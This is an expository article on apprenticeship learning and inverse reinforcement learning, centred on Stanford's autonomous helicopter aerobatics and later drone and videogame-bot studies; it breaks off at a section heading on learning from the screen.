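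Mistakes are expensive because an autonomous helicopter costs about $70,000, according to Ng and colleagues. This rules out the standard theoretical method for learning unknown dynamics, a family of algorithms called E³. These algorithms deliberately seek out states that the model predicts badly, until the model is accurate in every state the system can reach, and for a helicopter those include states that lead to a crash.

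Human exploration can be dangerous too. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, report that their first crash happened when a human pilot was testing the helicopter's limits. The pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

### Learning the dynamics without exploring

Abbeel and Ng proposed a loop in which the computer never explores on purpose:

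1. Record a pilot flying the task and fit a dynamics model to the recordings.
2. Find the best controller for that model in simulation.
3. Fly the controller on the real helicopter and stop if it does about as well as the pilot.
4. Otherwise, add the new flight to the data, fit the model again and go back to step 2.

Engineers often worked this way already, and Abbeel and Ng proved when it succeeds. Suppose the controller flies much worse than the pilot. In simulation it scored at least as well as the pilot's policy, because the solver could have chosen that policy. The pilot's recordings make the model accurate for the pilot's way of flying, so the model's score for the new controller must have been too high. That can only happen if the controller reaches states that the model predicts badly, and the failed flight provides data about those states. This can happen only a limited number of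 times before the model is accurate in all the states the controllers reach.

The theorem guarantees, with high probability, a controller that scores at most a chosen amount below the pilot. The numbers of rounds and flights required grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, but are still enormous. For a problem with 100 states, four actions, ten steps and a reward of at most 1 per step, the formula requires about 5 × 10¹⁶ demonstrations for a 95 percent chance of coming within 1 point of the teacher. In practice, Abbeel and colleagues never needed more than three rounds for the helicopter.

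The theorem limits the number of failed flights, but not how bad each one can be. Abbeel and Ng argue from experience that controllers designed to fly well are gentler than those designed to explore. Of the many dozens they had flown, none had ever deliberately jerked the helicopter around as the pilot did before the crash. The team also kept a safety pilot in charge of the radio transmitter, and the computer's commands reached the helicopter only while the pilot held down a switch (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, 2010).

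The proof also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters describes the real helicopter exactly. Abbeel, Coates and Ng concede that this is highly unlikely, but add that the procedure worked very well anyway. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed the assumption with a small change to the loop, based on an idea from DAgger. In each round, half of the new data comes from the current controller and half from a fixed source, such as the expert's flights. The resulting guarantee depends on how well the best available model fits all of this data, and it requires the fixed source to cover the states that a good controller would visit.

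### A model of accelerations

When a helicopter flying forwards suddenly turns its nose to the side, it keeps moving in its old direction for a while, so its forward speed becomes sideways speed although nothing has pushed it. The industry's standard linear models cannot represent this effect because they predict changes in forward and sideways speed directly. The Stanford model instead predicts only the accelerations along and around the helicopter's own axes, then uses ordinary geometry to calculate the new speed, position and orientation.

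For the axis that points down through the body, the equation has the form

acceleration = g + Av + Cu + Es + D + noise.

Here g is the part of gravity along this axis, v is the speed along it, u is the collective and s measures the helicopter's overall speed. The Es term accounts for the extra lift a rotor produces when it moves quickly into undisturbed air. Gravity is known, and linear regression on the flight data estimates A, C, D and E. The whole model has six such equations with 18 coefficients in total. The engineers chose which terms to include by checking how accurately different versions simulated two-second stretches of flight.

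For the flips and rolls, the team fitted the model to five minutes of data. The pilot moved each control back and forth at a range of frequencies, so a person did some deliberate exploring, although the computer did none. All of this flying was upright because the sensors were less accurate upside down, but the model was good enough for the flips and rolls without further rounds. In the model, the forces on a helicopter other than gravity are the same in any orientation, so data from upright flights also help to model inverted flight. The funnels, which are fast circles, were harder to model, so the team added recordings of the pilot flying them and then did two more rounds of the loop.

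### The linear quadratic regulator

Given a model and a reward, the program still has to compute a controller. It builds on the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method that applies when the next state is a linear function of the present state and controls, and the cost is quadratic:

next state = As + Bu + noise, cost = sᵀQs + uᵀRu.

The lists s and u hold the state and the controls, A and B are tables of numbers that describe the dynamics, and Q and R hold the weights. In the simplest case, the cost is a weighted sum of squares.

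Suppose a helicopter is e metres above its target height, and a command u changes its height by u metres in one step. The next error is then e + u. Let the penalty for each step be e² + ru², where r is the weight on control effort and is initially 1.

The method works backwards from the end. With one command left, the controller minimises u² + (e + u)², the cost of the command plus the cost of the error that remains. Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −e/2, so the best command corrects half the error. These two costs come to 0.5e², and the present error adds e², for a total of 1.5e².

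With two commands left, the controller minimises u² + 1.5(e + u)². The best command is now −0.6e, and the total cost is 1.6e². With three left, the best command is −0.615e. The fraction soon settles at about 0.618.

The best command is always a fixed fraction of the error, and the remaining cost is a multiple of e². The same pattern holds with many variables, but the fraction becomes a table of numbers that turns the state into commands. A computer can work out this table quickly, and using it in flight takes only some multiplication and addition.

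The weights determine how aggressively the controller acts. If r is 10, which penalizes effort heavily, the best command corrects 27 percent of the error in each step. If r is 0.1, it corrects 92 percent.

### From straight lines to flips

To follow a target trajectory, the program replaces the state at each moment with the difference between the actual and target states. But a helicopter's dynamics are not linear, especially when it turns upside down. The team therefore used differential dynamic programming, which repeats two steps. The program first approximates the dynamics with a linear model at every point along the path the helicopter would fly under the current controller. It then solves the resulting linear quadratic problem to get a new controller.

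This did not work at first for the flips and rolls. In the team's hand-written target trajectories, the helicopter turned over while staying in exactly the same place. No real helicopter can do this, because its thrust points sideways when it is halfway over. The first controller strayed so far from the target that the linear approximations were useless. To solve this, the team started with an artificial model in which the helicopter moved almost perfectly to the next target state by itself. They then blended in the real dynamics a little at a time, computing a new controller after each change.

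Other problems appeared only on the real helicopter. The early controllers switched rapidly between high and low commands and flew badly, so the team added a penalty for changing the controls from one step to the next. This worked for the funnels, but flips and rolls need some fast changes. For these manoeuvres, the program first planned the best sequence of commands for a flight without disturbances and then penalised only unplanned changes.

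Wind and model errors also kept the helicopter turned slightly away from its target orientation. The team penalized the running total of past orientation errors, so the penalty for a small error grew the longer it lasted. Without this penalty on heading, the funnels had heading errors of 20 to 40 degrees, and the controllers often failed entirely.

### Weights that were unsafe to fly

After these additions, the reward had 24 features, which were the squares of the controls, the changes in the controls, the errors in the helicopter's state and the running totals of past errors. Each feature needed a weight. For their earlier helicopter, which hovered and flew upright competition manoeuvres, Ng and colleagues had simply chosen weights that made the terms roughly equal in size.

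For the aerobatics, Abbeel and colleagues recorded a pilot's flight and applied the 2004 algorithm, but the reward weights it produced from round to round were often unsafe to fly. The team therefore followed the algorithm only loosely, adjusting by hand the weights of the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. This took only a few rounds.

In an example from *Apprenticeship Learning For Helicopter Control*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2009) increase the penalty on the controls and decrease the penalty on position errors if the controller uses larger commands than the pilot but stays closer to the target position.

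The 2004 algorithm can respond differently to the same situation. Suppose the pilot's average squared position error is 4 and average squared command is 1, while the controller's figures are 1 and 3. In the first round, the projection version sets the reward weights to the pilot's figures minus the controller's, which gives 3 for position errors and −2 for commands. The positive weight rewards the helicopter for being away from its target. A person would reduce the penalty on position errors without turning it into a reward. The parking study later used a constraint to prevent a similar problem with driving in reverse.

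The team did not publish the unsafe weights, so wrong signs may not have been the main problem. Weights with the right signs can also be dangerous. Coates, Abbeel and Ng explain that if a penalty is too small, the helicopter can drift into states that the model predicts badly, and if it is too large, the controller can respond to small errors with large, unsafe commands.

In the height example, suppose the helicopter starts 1 metre too high and responds to each command two steps later than the model predicts. With r = 10, the controller overshoots the target by just under 20 centimetres and then settles. With r = 0.1, it overshoots by 1.8 metres, then by 3.2 metres in the other direction, and the swings keep growing. In a simulator without the delay, both controllers work well. Delays mattered for the real helicopter too. In the team's simulator tests, noise in the estimated state and the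 delay from a filter that removed vibration from the sensor readings affected performance most.

This is consistent with the 2004 algorithm's guarantee, which covers only the best policy in the final collection, so any of the others may be terrible. A terrible policy did no harm in the highway simulator, but it can crash a helicopter on its first flight. The mixed policy does not help, because it would use a bad policy on some flights.

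The guarantee also assumes that the dynamics model is correct. The 2005 theorem allows for unknown dynamics but assumes the reward is given. The helicopter team had to find both the dynamics and the reward, a case neither theorem covers.

The pilot played a small part in choosing the reward for the flips. The team spent about an hour setting the weights by hand, until the controller could flip indefinitely in the simulator. On the real helicopter, this controller oscillated. The pilot's flips did not, so the team got the final controller by increasing the penalty on changes in the controls. They used the same weights for the rolls. Abbeel and colleagues write in their abstract that a pilot flew the helicopter to "help us find" a model and a reward function, which is accurate but easy to misread as meaning that an algorithm inferred the reward.

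The hand-written targets made the choice of weights more important. Since the helicopter could not flip in one place, it always had a large error, and the weights determined which kind. Coates, Abbeel and Ng report that a wide range of weights worked once they replaced these targets with trajectories inferred from several of the pilot's flights.

### The four manoeuvres

The helicopter was an XCell Tempest, a competition model about 1.4 metres long and weighing 13 pounds. A computer on the ground estimated its state and sent commands ten times a second. The main satellite receiver was accurate to about 2 centimetres, but only when its antenna pointed at the sky. For flips and rolls, the team used either four other receivers or cameras on the ground, which were accurate to about 25 centimetres.

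In the flip, the helicopter pitches forward through a full turn. It loses height when it is vertical, because the rotor cannot push upwards. Once the helicopter is upside down, the controller applies negative collective to climb again while the turn continues. The roll is the same manoeuvre around the axis from nose to tail. The helicopter repeated both manoeuvres without stopping to hover in between, so it had to correct its errors while turning over.

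In a funnel, the helicopter flies sideways in a circle with its tail or nose pointing at the centre. It leans steeply so that the rotor's thrust both holds it up and keeps it on the circle. For a circle of radius r flown at speed v, the lean angle is atan(v²/(rg)), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The tail-in funnel was flown at 5.3 metres per second with a radius of 5 metres, which gives an angle of about 30 degrees.

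Abbeel and colleagues give accuracy figures only for the tail-in funnel, though they describe the nose-in funnel as similarly repeatable. Over twelve circuits, the tail-in funnel's root-mean-square error was 1.5 metres in position and 15 degrees in heading. The position error is almost a third of the circle's radius, but they write that expert pilots can maintain this accuracy for one or two circuits at most. They give no measurements of a pilot's funnels for comparison.

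In 2010, Abbeel and colleagues rated the helicopter's funnels as expert level but its flips and rolls as novice level, meaning reliable but significantly worse than their own pilot's. The helicopter should roll in one place, but its position during the rolls had a standard deviation of about 4.6 metres, more than three times its length.

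## Helicopter airshows learned from several imperfect flights

The Stanford team wrote the target paths for its first flips and rolls by hand, but hand-written paths failed repeatedly for a harder manoeuvre called the *tic-toc*. In a tic-toc, the helicopter points its tail at the ground and pitches quickly back and forth on the spot, like an upside-down pendulum. Its pitch, thrust, height and sideways movement all affect one another.

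Garett Oku, the team's pilot, could fly a tic-toc, so the team took the path from his flights. *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2008) presents an algorithm that compares several imperfect flights and estimates the path the pilot was trying to fly. Using this path, the helicopter completed the tic-toc on the first attempt and went on to fly whole airshows.

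### Why one flight is not enough and averaging fails

One advantage of a recorded flight over a hand-written path as a target is that a real helicopter has flown it, but the recording also contains the pilot's mistakes. *Apprenticeship Learning For Helicopter Control* explains that a pilot who tries to flip on the spot often drifts away from the starting point, and a controller that follows the recording will drift in the same way. The team flew from single recordings for a time. Stanford University's project page has videos of flips and rolls learned from one demonstration in June 2007, and of flips learned from several in September.

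Pilots tend to make different mistakes on different flights, so combining the flights should cancel some of the mistakes. But simply averaging the recorded states at each moment can produce a path that no helicopter could fly. Suppose a pilot records two four-second flights, each with a single one-second flip. In flight A the flip starts after one second, and in flight B after two. The table gives the angle through which the helicopter has turned.

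| Time (seconds) | Flight A | Flight B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 1.5 | 180° | 0° | 90° |
| 2 | 360° | 0° | 180° |
| 2.5 | 360° | 180° | 270° |
| 3 | 360° | 360° | 360° |

The average flip takes two seconds instead of one. At two seconds, both real helicopters are upright and their rotors push them up with a force equal to their weight. The average helicopter has the same rotor setting but is upside down, so its rotor would push it towards the ground and it would accelerate downwards at twice the rate of a falling stone. Yet the average of the two recorded heights hardly changes then.

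Aligning the two flips in time would fix this example but would not be enough in general. A helicopter's dynamics are nonlinear, so even the average of two well-aligned flights may be a trajectory the helicopter cannot fly.

### A hidden path behind the recordings

The algorithm of Coates and colleagues treats each recording as a distorted copy of one hidden path, the flight the pilot intended. Let z(t) be the helicopter's state and controls at step t of this path, and let y(j) be the j-th entry in one of the recordings. The two main assumptions are

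z(t + 1) = f(z(t)) + b(t) + noise,

y(j) = z(τ(j)) + d(j) + noise.

In the first equation, the intended path roughly follows the dynamics model f, with a correction b(t) for the model's errors. In the second, entry j of the recording corresponds to step τ(j) of the intended path, shifted by the pilot's drift d(j). The noise in the second equation includes both sensor errors and the pilot's small mistakes.

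The hidden path has twice as many steps as an average recording. From one recorded entry to the next, τ can advance by one, two or three steps, so the pilot can fly any part of the manoeuvre at 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal pace. This range is enough to line up the flips in the example. If the intended path has 1.5 seconds of hovering before the flip, flight A flies that part at 1.5 times the normal pace and flight B at 0.75 times.

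The program has to estimate the path and the timing together, although each would be fairly easy to find if the other were known. It therefore alternates between them:

1. Stretch every recording evenly to the length of the hidden path, and start with default values for the amounts of noise.
2. Estimate the hidden path from the recordings, using the present timing.
3. Re-estimate the amounts of noise from the differences between the path, the recordings and the dynamics model.
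4. Find the best new timing for each recording, using the present path.
5. Re-estimate how often the pilot advances by one, two or three steps, and go back to step 2 until the results settle.

Step 2 uses a Kalman smoother, a standard method that combines uncertain measurements with the predictions of a dynamics model. Suppose the model predicts a height of 10 metres with a variance of 1, and a recording gives 13 metres with a variance of 4. The smoother weights each figure by one divided by its variance, which gives (10 × 1 + 13 × 0.25) / 1.25 = 10.6 metres. It passes through the whole flight forwards and then backwards, so each estimate also uses later measurements. Because the estimates take the model's predictions into account, the resulting trajectory stays close to one a helicopter can fly.

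Step 4 uses dynamic time warping, which speech researchers developed to match words spoken at different speeds. Let Q(j, t) be the best score for the recording up to entry j if that entry falls on step t. Then

Q(j, t) = match(j, t) + max over s = 1, 2, 3 of [log P(s) + Q(j − 1, t − s)],

where match(j, t) is the log-probability of the recorded entry at that step of the path and P(s) is the probability of advancing by s steps. A recording with 100 advances has 3¹⁰⁰ possible timings, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The formula finds the best one with at most a few tens of thousands of comparisons, because it only has to remember the best way of reaching each pair of j and t.

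The alternation is approximate because step 4 treats the current best path as if it were certain. Coates and colleagues cannot guarantee that this improves the overall fit, but they report that it worked very well in practice.

### Drift and the pilot's advice

If a helicopter slides four metres north during a series of flips, its position error barely changes from one moment to the next. Noise that varies independently at each step is a poor model of such an error. The term d(j) therefore changes slowly and randomly over the flight, and each recording has its own. The team used it only for position.

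A slow slide could still be part of the intended manoeuvre, and one recording is not enough to tell whether it is. Several recordings help if the pilot drifts in a different direction each time. If the pilot always drifts north, the algorithm cannot distinguish the drift from the intended manoeuvre unless someone specifies that the helicopter should stay in place.

The team did tell it. Oku knew that a good flip, roll or tic-toc stays near one spot, and the team entered this advice as an extra measurement at every step:

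0 = position(t) + noise.

The variance of the noise determines how strictly the program applies the advice. With zero variance, the program would specify the same impossible flip as the hand-written targets. With a larger variance, it weighs the advice to hold a fixed position against the recordings and the dynamics model.

For the first airshow, the team also specified that loops should lie in a single vertical plane and that *hurricanes*, fast circles flown backwards, should lie in a horizontal one. The team did not specify that loops should be round, but the loops in the inferred path were rounder and more consistent than any the pilot had flown.

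### Correcting the dynamics model along the path

The same recordings improved the dynamics model. The basic model had worked for hovering and funnels, but during some aerobatics its predictions of vertical acceleration were wrong by up to 3g, three times the acceleration due to gravity. A helicopter stirs up a lot of air, which then affects its flight. The model's state includes position, speed and orientation but nothing about the air.

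Measuring the airflow would be difficult, but it tends to be similar each time the helicopter flies the same manoeuvre. In *Apprenticeship Learning for Autonomous Flight and Surgical Robotics*, Abbeel compares this to human muscle memory. The model's errors look scattered until the recordings are aligned. They then occur at the same points in the manoeuvre and have similar sizes, so the program can learn to correct for them.

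During alignment, the correction is just the term b(t), an extra acceleration that changes slowly along the path. Afterwards, the program fits a separate dynamics model for every moment t of the manoeuvre. Data recorded at another moment t′ have the weight

W(t′) = exp(−(t − t′)² / σ²),

where σ is between one and two seconds. With σ = 1, data from one second away have a weight of 0.37, and data from two seconds away only 0.02. The weights depend only on time, so the computer can prepare all the models before take-off. During flight the controller consults the model about 52,000 times a second, which would not leave enough time to fit new ones.

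These models apply only along one path, and they make the simulator a poor test of the controller. Abbeel and colleagues found that flight in simulation was nearly perfect, because the learned corrections make the simulated helicopter agree closely with its target, but the first real airshow was much less accurate.

### What the program learned and what the engineers chose

The controller again minimised a weighted sum of squared deviations from target values for the helicopter's state, its controls and the changes in its controls. The targets now came from the demonstrations. The engineers still chose the form of this sum and set the weights by hand.

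Many settings of the weights worked with these targets, and scaling the terms to roughly equal size was often enough. A helicopter can nearly match every part of a flyable target at once, so the controller rarely has to trade one error for another.

The pilot's demonstrations supplied the desirable trajectories, but the engineers set the penalties for leaving them. Descriptions of this work still often call it reward learning. Abbeel and colleagues present the path algorithm under the heading "Learning a Reward Function from Multiple Demonstrations". *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with the 2009 article, explains that the reward must specify both the trajectories and the penalties, and treats both as learned from the pilot. The 2008 paper is more exact, noting that inverse reinforcement learning extracts "a reward function (rather than a trajectory)".

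The result therefore has the same weakness as a recorded path, because a penalty for leaving one loop does not help the helicopter fly a larger one. For other missions, Abbeel and colleagues suggest learning a library of short manoeuvres and having a planner put them in order. Abbeel later applied the same approach to surgical robots that tie knots. He lists two limitations of that work, which are that the learned movements depended on the starting conditions and that the robots could not see.

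### From the first flight to the airshow

Teaching the helicopter a new manoeuvre took less than an hour. The procedure was as follows:

1. Record 20 minutes of flying and fit the basic dynamics model. The team did this once and used the model for every manoeuvre.
2. Record about ten demonstrations of the new manoeuvre and keep the best ones, usually about five.
3. Infer the target path and fit the local dynamics models.
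4. Compute a controller and fly it.
5. If the flight is not good enough, add its data to the local models and go back to step 4.

The engineers picked the recordings in step 2, so the program never processed the pilot's worst attempts. In step 5 they updated only the dynamics models and kept the target path unchanged. Inferring the path again would have taken several minutes, while computing a new controller took seconds, so they could make several test flights on one eight-minute tank of fuel.

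The controller extends the linear quadratic regulator used for the first flips. A regulator computed before take-off relies on approximations that hold only near the planned path, and a gust can push the helicopter too far from it. The ground computer therefore calculated a new controller 20 times a second, starting from the helicopter's actual state and looking two seconds ahead. Beyond those two seconds, it used cost estimates prepared before the flight.

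In the team's simulations, looking five seconds ahead would have been ideal, because the helicopter usually needs about that long to return to its path after a disturbance. The computer could manage only two seconds, enough to bring the helicopter about 80 percent of the way back. On a calm day, the helicopter completed an airshow even without looking ahead, though less accurately. In winds of about 20 miles per hour, constant recomputation allowed it to complete manoeuvres it could not otherwise have flown. In one tic-toc, the wind blew it so far away that it had to turn 90 degrees to come back.

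### How well it flew

The first airshow combined loops, stall-turns, a hurricane, flips, rolls, a tic-toc and an inverted hover, among other manoeuvres, without pauses. On the first attempt, the helicopter's root-mean-square distance from the target path was 3.29 metres. After the team added data from its own flights to the dynamics models, this fell to 1.75 metres, still somewhat longer than the helicopter.

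In continuous rolls, the helicopter's position had a standard deviation of about 2.3 metres, compared with about 4.6 metres for the 2006 controller. The new system also used less thrust. It had both a new target path and new dynamics models, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

Coates and colleagues write that the helicopter flew better than the pilot's demonstrations in all cases, and Oku agreed. Their main evidence is a set of plots comparing three of the pilot's flights for each task with one autonomous flight that the team considered representative. The autonomous flight stays closer to the target than the pilot does. But the algorithm inferred that target from the pilot's flights, and the controller was designed only to follow it, so the plots mostly measure consistency. A stronger test would have been to have a panel of airshow judges score unlabelled flights.

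The range of manoeuvres is harder to dispute. Before this project, the most varied autonomous aerobatics were a split-S, a snap roll and a stall-turn. The group that flew them had recorded a pilot and then designed the sequence of commands by hand. The Stanford team put all three into the first ten seconds of its airshow for comparison. Eric Feron, a Georgia Tech professor who had worked on autonomous helicopters, called the range "by far the largest" in the field in a university press release, *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008).

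### Landing without engine power

When a helicopter's engine fails, a skilled pilot can still land it by *autorotation*. As the helicopter descends, air rushing up through the rotor keeps it spinning. Close to the ground, the pilot uses the energy stored in the rotor to slow the descent. If the rotor loses too much speed on the way down, the helicopter becomes hard or impossible to control. *Autonomous Autorotation of an RC Helicopter* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2008) presents the first autonomous controller to land a remote-controlled helicopter this way.

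The controller did not use a path inferred from several flights. The team divided the landing into three phases, each with its own target:

- **Glide.** The helicopter moves forwards at 8 metres per second and descends at 5, with the rotor turning at 1,150 revolutions per minute. The team chose these figures as typical of the pilot's own glides.
- **Flare.** From a height of 9 metres, the helicopter slows down along a recorded path. The team took the pilot's best demonstration and stretched it in time, so that it ended with no forward speed.
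- **Touchdown.** From half a metre up, the helicopter stays level and settles as the rotor slows.

The team slowed the flare down instead of copying the pilot exactly. The pilot can judge height well, and so prefers to arrive fast and convert forward speed into rotor speed at the last moment. The computer measured height less accurately than the pilot but rotor speed more accurately, so a slower approach was safer for it.

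Collecting data was also risky, because large control movements slow an unpowered rotor. The team recorded ten minutes of gentle autorotations and used powered flight to learn how the helicopter responds to large control movements. Only the equation for rotor speed was specific to autorotation.

The helicopter made 25 autonomous landings of this kind, all gentle and without damage. The engine was idling and disconnected from the rotor, but never off. The trial shows that the method works but cannot establish a very low accident rate, because even with an 11 percent chance of damage per landing, 25 landings in a row would be undamaged about one time in twenty.

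### Flying chaos from demonstrations of flips

In a manoeuvre called *chaos*, the helicopter flips over and over on the spot while spinning rapidly about its rotor shaft. Many pilots consider it the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre. The method described so far failed on it because the fast spin changed the effect of each control too quickly for the controller's linear approximations.

Abbeel and colleagues solved the problem by ignoring the direction of the nose. A helicopter's movement depends mainly on the tilt of its rotor, which looks the same from every side. They took recordings of ordinary flips, inferred the target path, and removed all rotation about the rotor shaft from both the path and the dynamics model. The controller then only had to flip the rotor disc, and the body could point in any direction. To turn a flip into the chaos maneuver, they set the spin to a constant 320 degrees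 per second.

The program also had to correct for the body's rotation between commands. The computer sends a command every twentieth of a second, and in that time the body turns 16 degrees, carrying the direction of a "forwards" tilt with it. The program rotates each command backwards by half that angle, 8 degrees, so that the errors in the first and second halves of the interval roughly cancel.

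The pilot did not have to demonstrate chaos for this, but the program did not work out how to fly it from flips alone. The engineers contributed the idea of separating the spin from the flip, the new form of the dynamics model and the spin rate.

### The safety pilot and other limits

The team kept its safety pilot and the switch on the radio transmitter. The computer sent commands to the transmitter through a socket that instructors normally use to train beginners. As soon as the pilot released the switch, the helicopter responded to the pilot's control sticks again.

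The helicopter also depended on the cameras and the computer on the ground. *Self-flying Stanford robocopter learn tricks though observation* (2008), a newspaper report, describes a day when moving clouds made the tracking camera lose the helicopter. The computer beeped, the researchers took over, and the helicopter landed safely. According to the report, the helicopter could not sense wind, and a sudden gust could still throw it off course.

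Abbeel and colleagues give no formal guarantee that their system would stay reliable if the aircraft changed. The linear quadratic regulator has known safety margins for certain errors in the strength and timing of its commands, but these do not directly cover a heavier load, a weaker engine, thinner air or worn control motors. Based on many successful flights and simulations, the team argues that the system was nearly as reliable as a human pilot for most manoeuvres, and that a human pilot offers no better guarantee. The system could correct for modest changes by refitting its dynamics models after a flight, much as a pilot needs a few minutes to get used to a different aircraft.

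### Aerobatics in 2025 and 2026

Recent research on autonomous aerobatics has mostly moved from helicopters to quadrotors, small drones with four rotors, and from human demonstrations to simulation. Eschmann and Loianno (2026) write in *HyperDrone* that learning from human demonstrations has become a dominant method for robot arms and walking robots but has not spread in the same way to aircraft. Many quadrotor researchers use imitation, but the expert is usually another program with information that the learner will not have in flight. Eschmann and Loianno trained a small drone to turn towards a target view by imitating such a program, in a simulator that can render millions of images a second.

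One likely reason for the change is that quadrotors are easier to simulate. A few standard equations often describe their flight accurately enough, which was not true of the Stanford helicopter. Engineers can also randomly vary the simulated dynamics during training so that the policy tolerates the remaining errors.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach without demonstrations. A person describes a manoeuvre as a series of points in the air, each with a desired tilt. The drone earns its main reward when it passes through a point, and earns more the closer its position and tilt are to the desired ones. Smaller terms in the reward discourage abrupt commands and encourage the drone to face the way it is flying, as human pilots tend to. An untrained drone would almost never reach a point by chance, so training starts it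 close to the points and gradually moves the start further back.

The resulting policy repeatedly flew a real drone upside down through a moving gate. The Stanford method could not have done this with a single inferred path, because the right path depends on where the gate is. Han and colleagues also criticize an earlier system that learned aerobatics by imitation for relying on good expert demonstrations and on reference paths computed in advance. *Deep Drone Acrobatics*, from the University of Zurich, describes that system, which was also trained in simulation.

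Without demonstrations, engineers again have to write the reward. *AcroRL* (2026) trains a quadrotor to turn upside down almost on the spot, and on a real drone the position error stayed below 0.33 metres. But its reward applies only to this manoeuvre, so other acrobatics would require a new design and new tuning. In *TACO*, Yin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) say that acrobatic controllers usually work for only one type of manoeuvre, and propose a single training framework for several.

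People can also judge flights instead of demonstrating them. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) trains a quadrotor in simulation using human preferences between manoeuvres, then flies the result on a real drone. This suits aerobatics because a person can recognise a good tic-toc without being able to fly one.

Research on aeroplanes still uses demonstrations. *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends supervised learning wherever flight data are available, and describes an earlier study that trained neural networks on 30 demonstrations of an Immelmann turn, a half loop followed by a half roll. The 2026 paper calls the Stanford helicopter research the most prominent in the area.

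Simulation has not removed the need to learn from real flights either. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues point out that a policy trained in simulation and then left unchanged can fail when the wind or the drone's condition differs from what it was trained for. Engineers therefore leave wide safety margins, which make the drone less agile. Ren and colleagues propose that the drone continue learning as it flies. The Stanford team did something similar when it refitted its dynamics models between flights, which reduced the position error from 3.29 to 1.75 metres.

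## Videogame players

Most videogames keep a score, which researchers can use to test an inferred reward. They hide the score, infer a reward from recorded play, train a program on that reward, and then see how many points the program earns. The helicopter team could not check its inferred target paths in this way, because nobody had written down the manoeuvres the pilot intended. A game is also its own simulator, so a program can fail many times without damaging equipment.

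The first bots trained with inferred rewards were designed to seem human, a quality that game scores don't measure.

### A bot for Unreal Tournament

In the first-person shooter Unreal Tournament, players see through their character's eyes and hunt each other around a map. The game's standard bots can aim very accurately and have access to the whole map. Tastan and Sukthankar (2011), in *Learning Policies for First Person Shooter Games Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that bots also differ from people in what they value. For example, a person whose character is badly wounded may still chase an opponent for the thrill of it. They tried to infer such values from an expert's play.

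Tastan and Sukthankar's bot has separate modes for attacking, exploring and aiming, and hand-written rules switch between them. In attack mode it distinguishes 12 states, which combine four levels of health with three distances to the enemy. It has four actions: shoot while moving, shoot without moving, move without shooting, or stand still. Tastan and Sukthankar recorded 45 minutes of an expert's fights, cut them into quarter-second windows, and took the expert's most frequent action in each state as the policy to explain. They then used Ng and Russell's linear program from 2000 to find a reward for each state, and a standard solver to turn the rewards into a policy.

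With so few states, learning a reward first can change the fighter's behavior very little. The linear program allows only rewards that make the expert's usual action optimal, so solving the same decision process with them returns that action, except where two actions tie. A table of the expert's most frequent action in each of the 12 states would have produced a fighter that behaves much the same.

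The learned reward mattered more in exploration mode. Tastan and Sukthankar divided the map into cells and learned separate rewards from each 15-second stretch of the expert's exploring. Cells the expert had not visited got a reward of zero, but the solver could still compute a route from them to the places the expert favoured. In five-minute runs, the bot collected significantly more health packs than two standard bots, though it had the advantage of demonstrations recorded on the same map.

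The researchers handled aiming without a reward. They fitted a bell curve to the expert's aiming errors, with a standard deviation of 9.4 degrees for close targets and 3.8 degrees for distant ones, and the bot drew its own errors from that curve.

Thirteen men aged 18 to 28 then fought the learned bot and a standard one. The researchers told them that one opponent was a person. Eleven of the 13 rated the learned bot's overall play as human-like, compared with five for the standard bot. When they watched a film of the two bots fighting each other, nine rated the learned bot as human-like and seven rated the standard bot that way, which is not a significant difference. Tastan and Sukthankar note that viewers could slow the film down and spot repeated patterns and glitches.

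The study shows that the whole bot could pass for a person in a fight, but it does not show that the inferred reward was responsible. The bot also imitated human aiming errors, which removed one of the most common signs of a bot, overly accurate shooting. Tastan and Sukthankar did not report any of the learned rewards, so readers cannot tell whether those rewards favor behavior such as reckless chases.

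### What the weights said about a Mario player

Lee, Luo and colleagues (2014) did publish some of the weights for their Super Mario controller. *Learning a Super Mario Controller from Examples of Human Play* applied Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm to Infinite Mario Bros, a version of the game that researchers often use. The program's input was a five-by-five grid of blocks around Mario, along with 20 features such as whether he was jumping and the direction of the nearest coin or enemy. Each action was a combination of four keys.

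The expert was the most skilful of three players and completed three levels six times each. These recordings contained 3,413 different states, and the program estimated the game's dynamics by counting how often one state followed another. The researchers kept the levels simple, with two kinds of enemy and no gaps to fall into. After ten iterations, the learned policy's feature expectations almost matched the expert's:

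| Feature | Weight | Expert's total | Learned policy's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing enemies by stomping | +0.489 | 9.35 | 9.42 |
| Being close to a shell | +0.013 | 9.84 | 9.87 |
| Collecting coins | −0.019 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hitting bricks | −0.045 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Moving right | −0.076 | 6.42 | 6.07 |
| Jumping | −0.607 | 1.74 | 1.75 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the expert strongly prefers to move right and gives the highest priority to nearby shells, which turtle-like enemies leave behind. This conclusion matches the feature expectations but not the weights, which assign the highest value to stomping on enemies, almost none to shells, and a slightly negative value to moving right.

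A feature can have a high total but a low weight if it is a by-product of something else. For instance, Mario has to move right to meet the next enemy, whether or not moving right is rewarded in itself. The penalty for jumping may mean that jumps are only worthwhile when they end on an enemy. But neither interpretation of the weights is reliable, because the 2004 algorithm guarantees only that the learner's totals come close to the expert's.

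Of 70 people who watched clips of the controller and the human expert, 26 percent agreed that the controller played like a human, and 66 percent agreed that the expert did. The best program in a 2012 competition for human-like Mario players had received almost the same rating as the controller, from different judges.

The controller never picked up a flower, perhaps because flowers often lay outside its small grid. It also took the same action every time it was in a given state. Lee and colleagues point out that if a player runs into a wall ten times and then jumps over it, the controller may learn to keep running into the wall.

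### Learning from the screen

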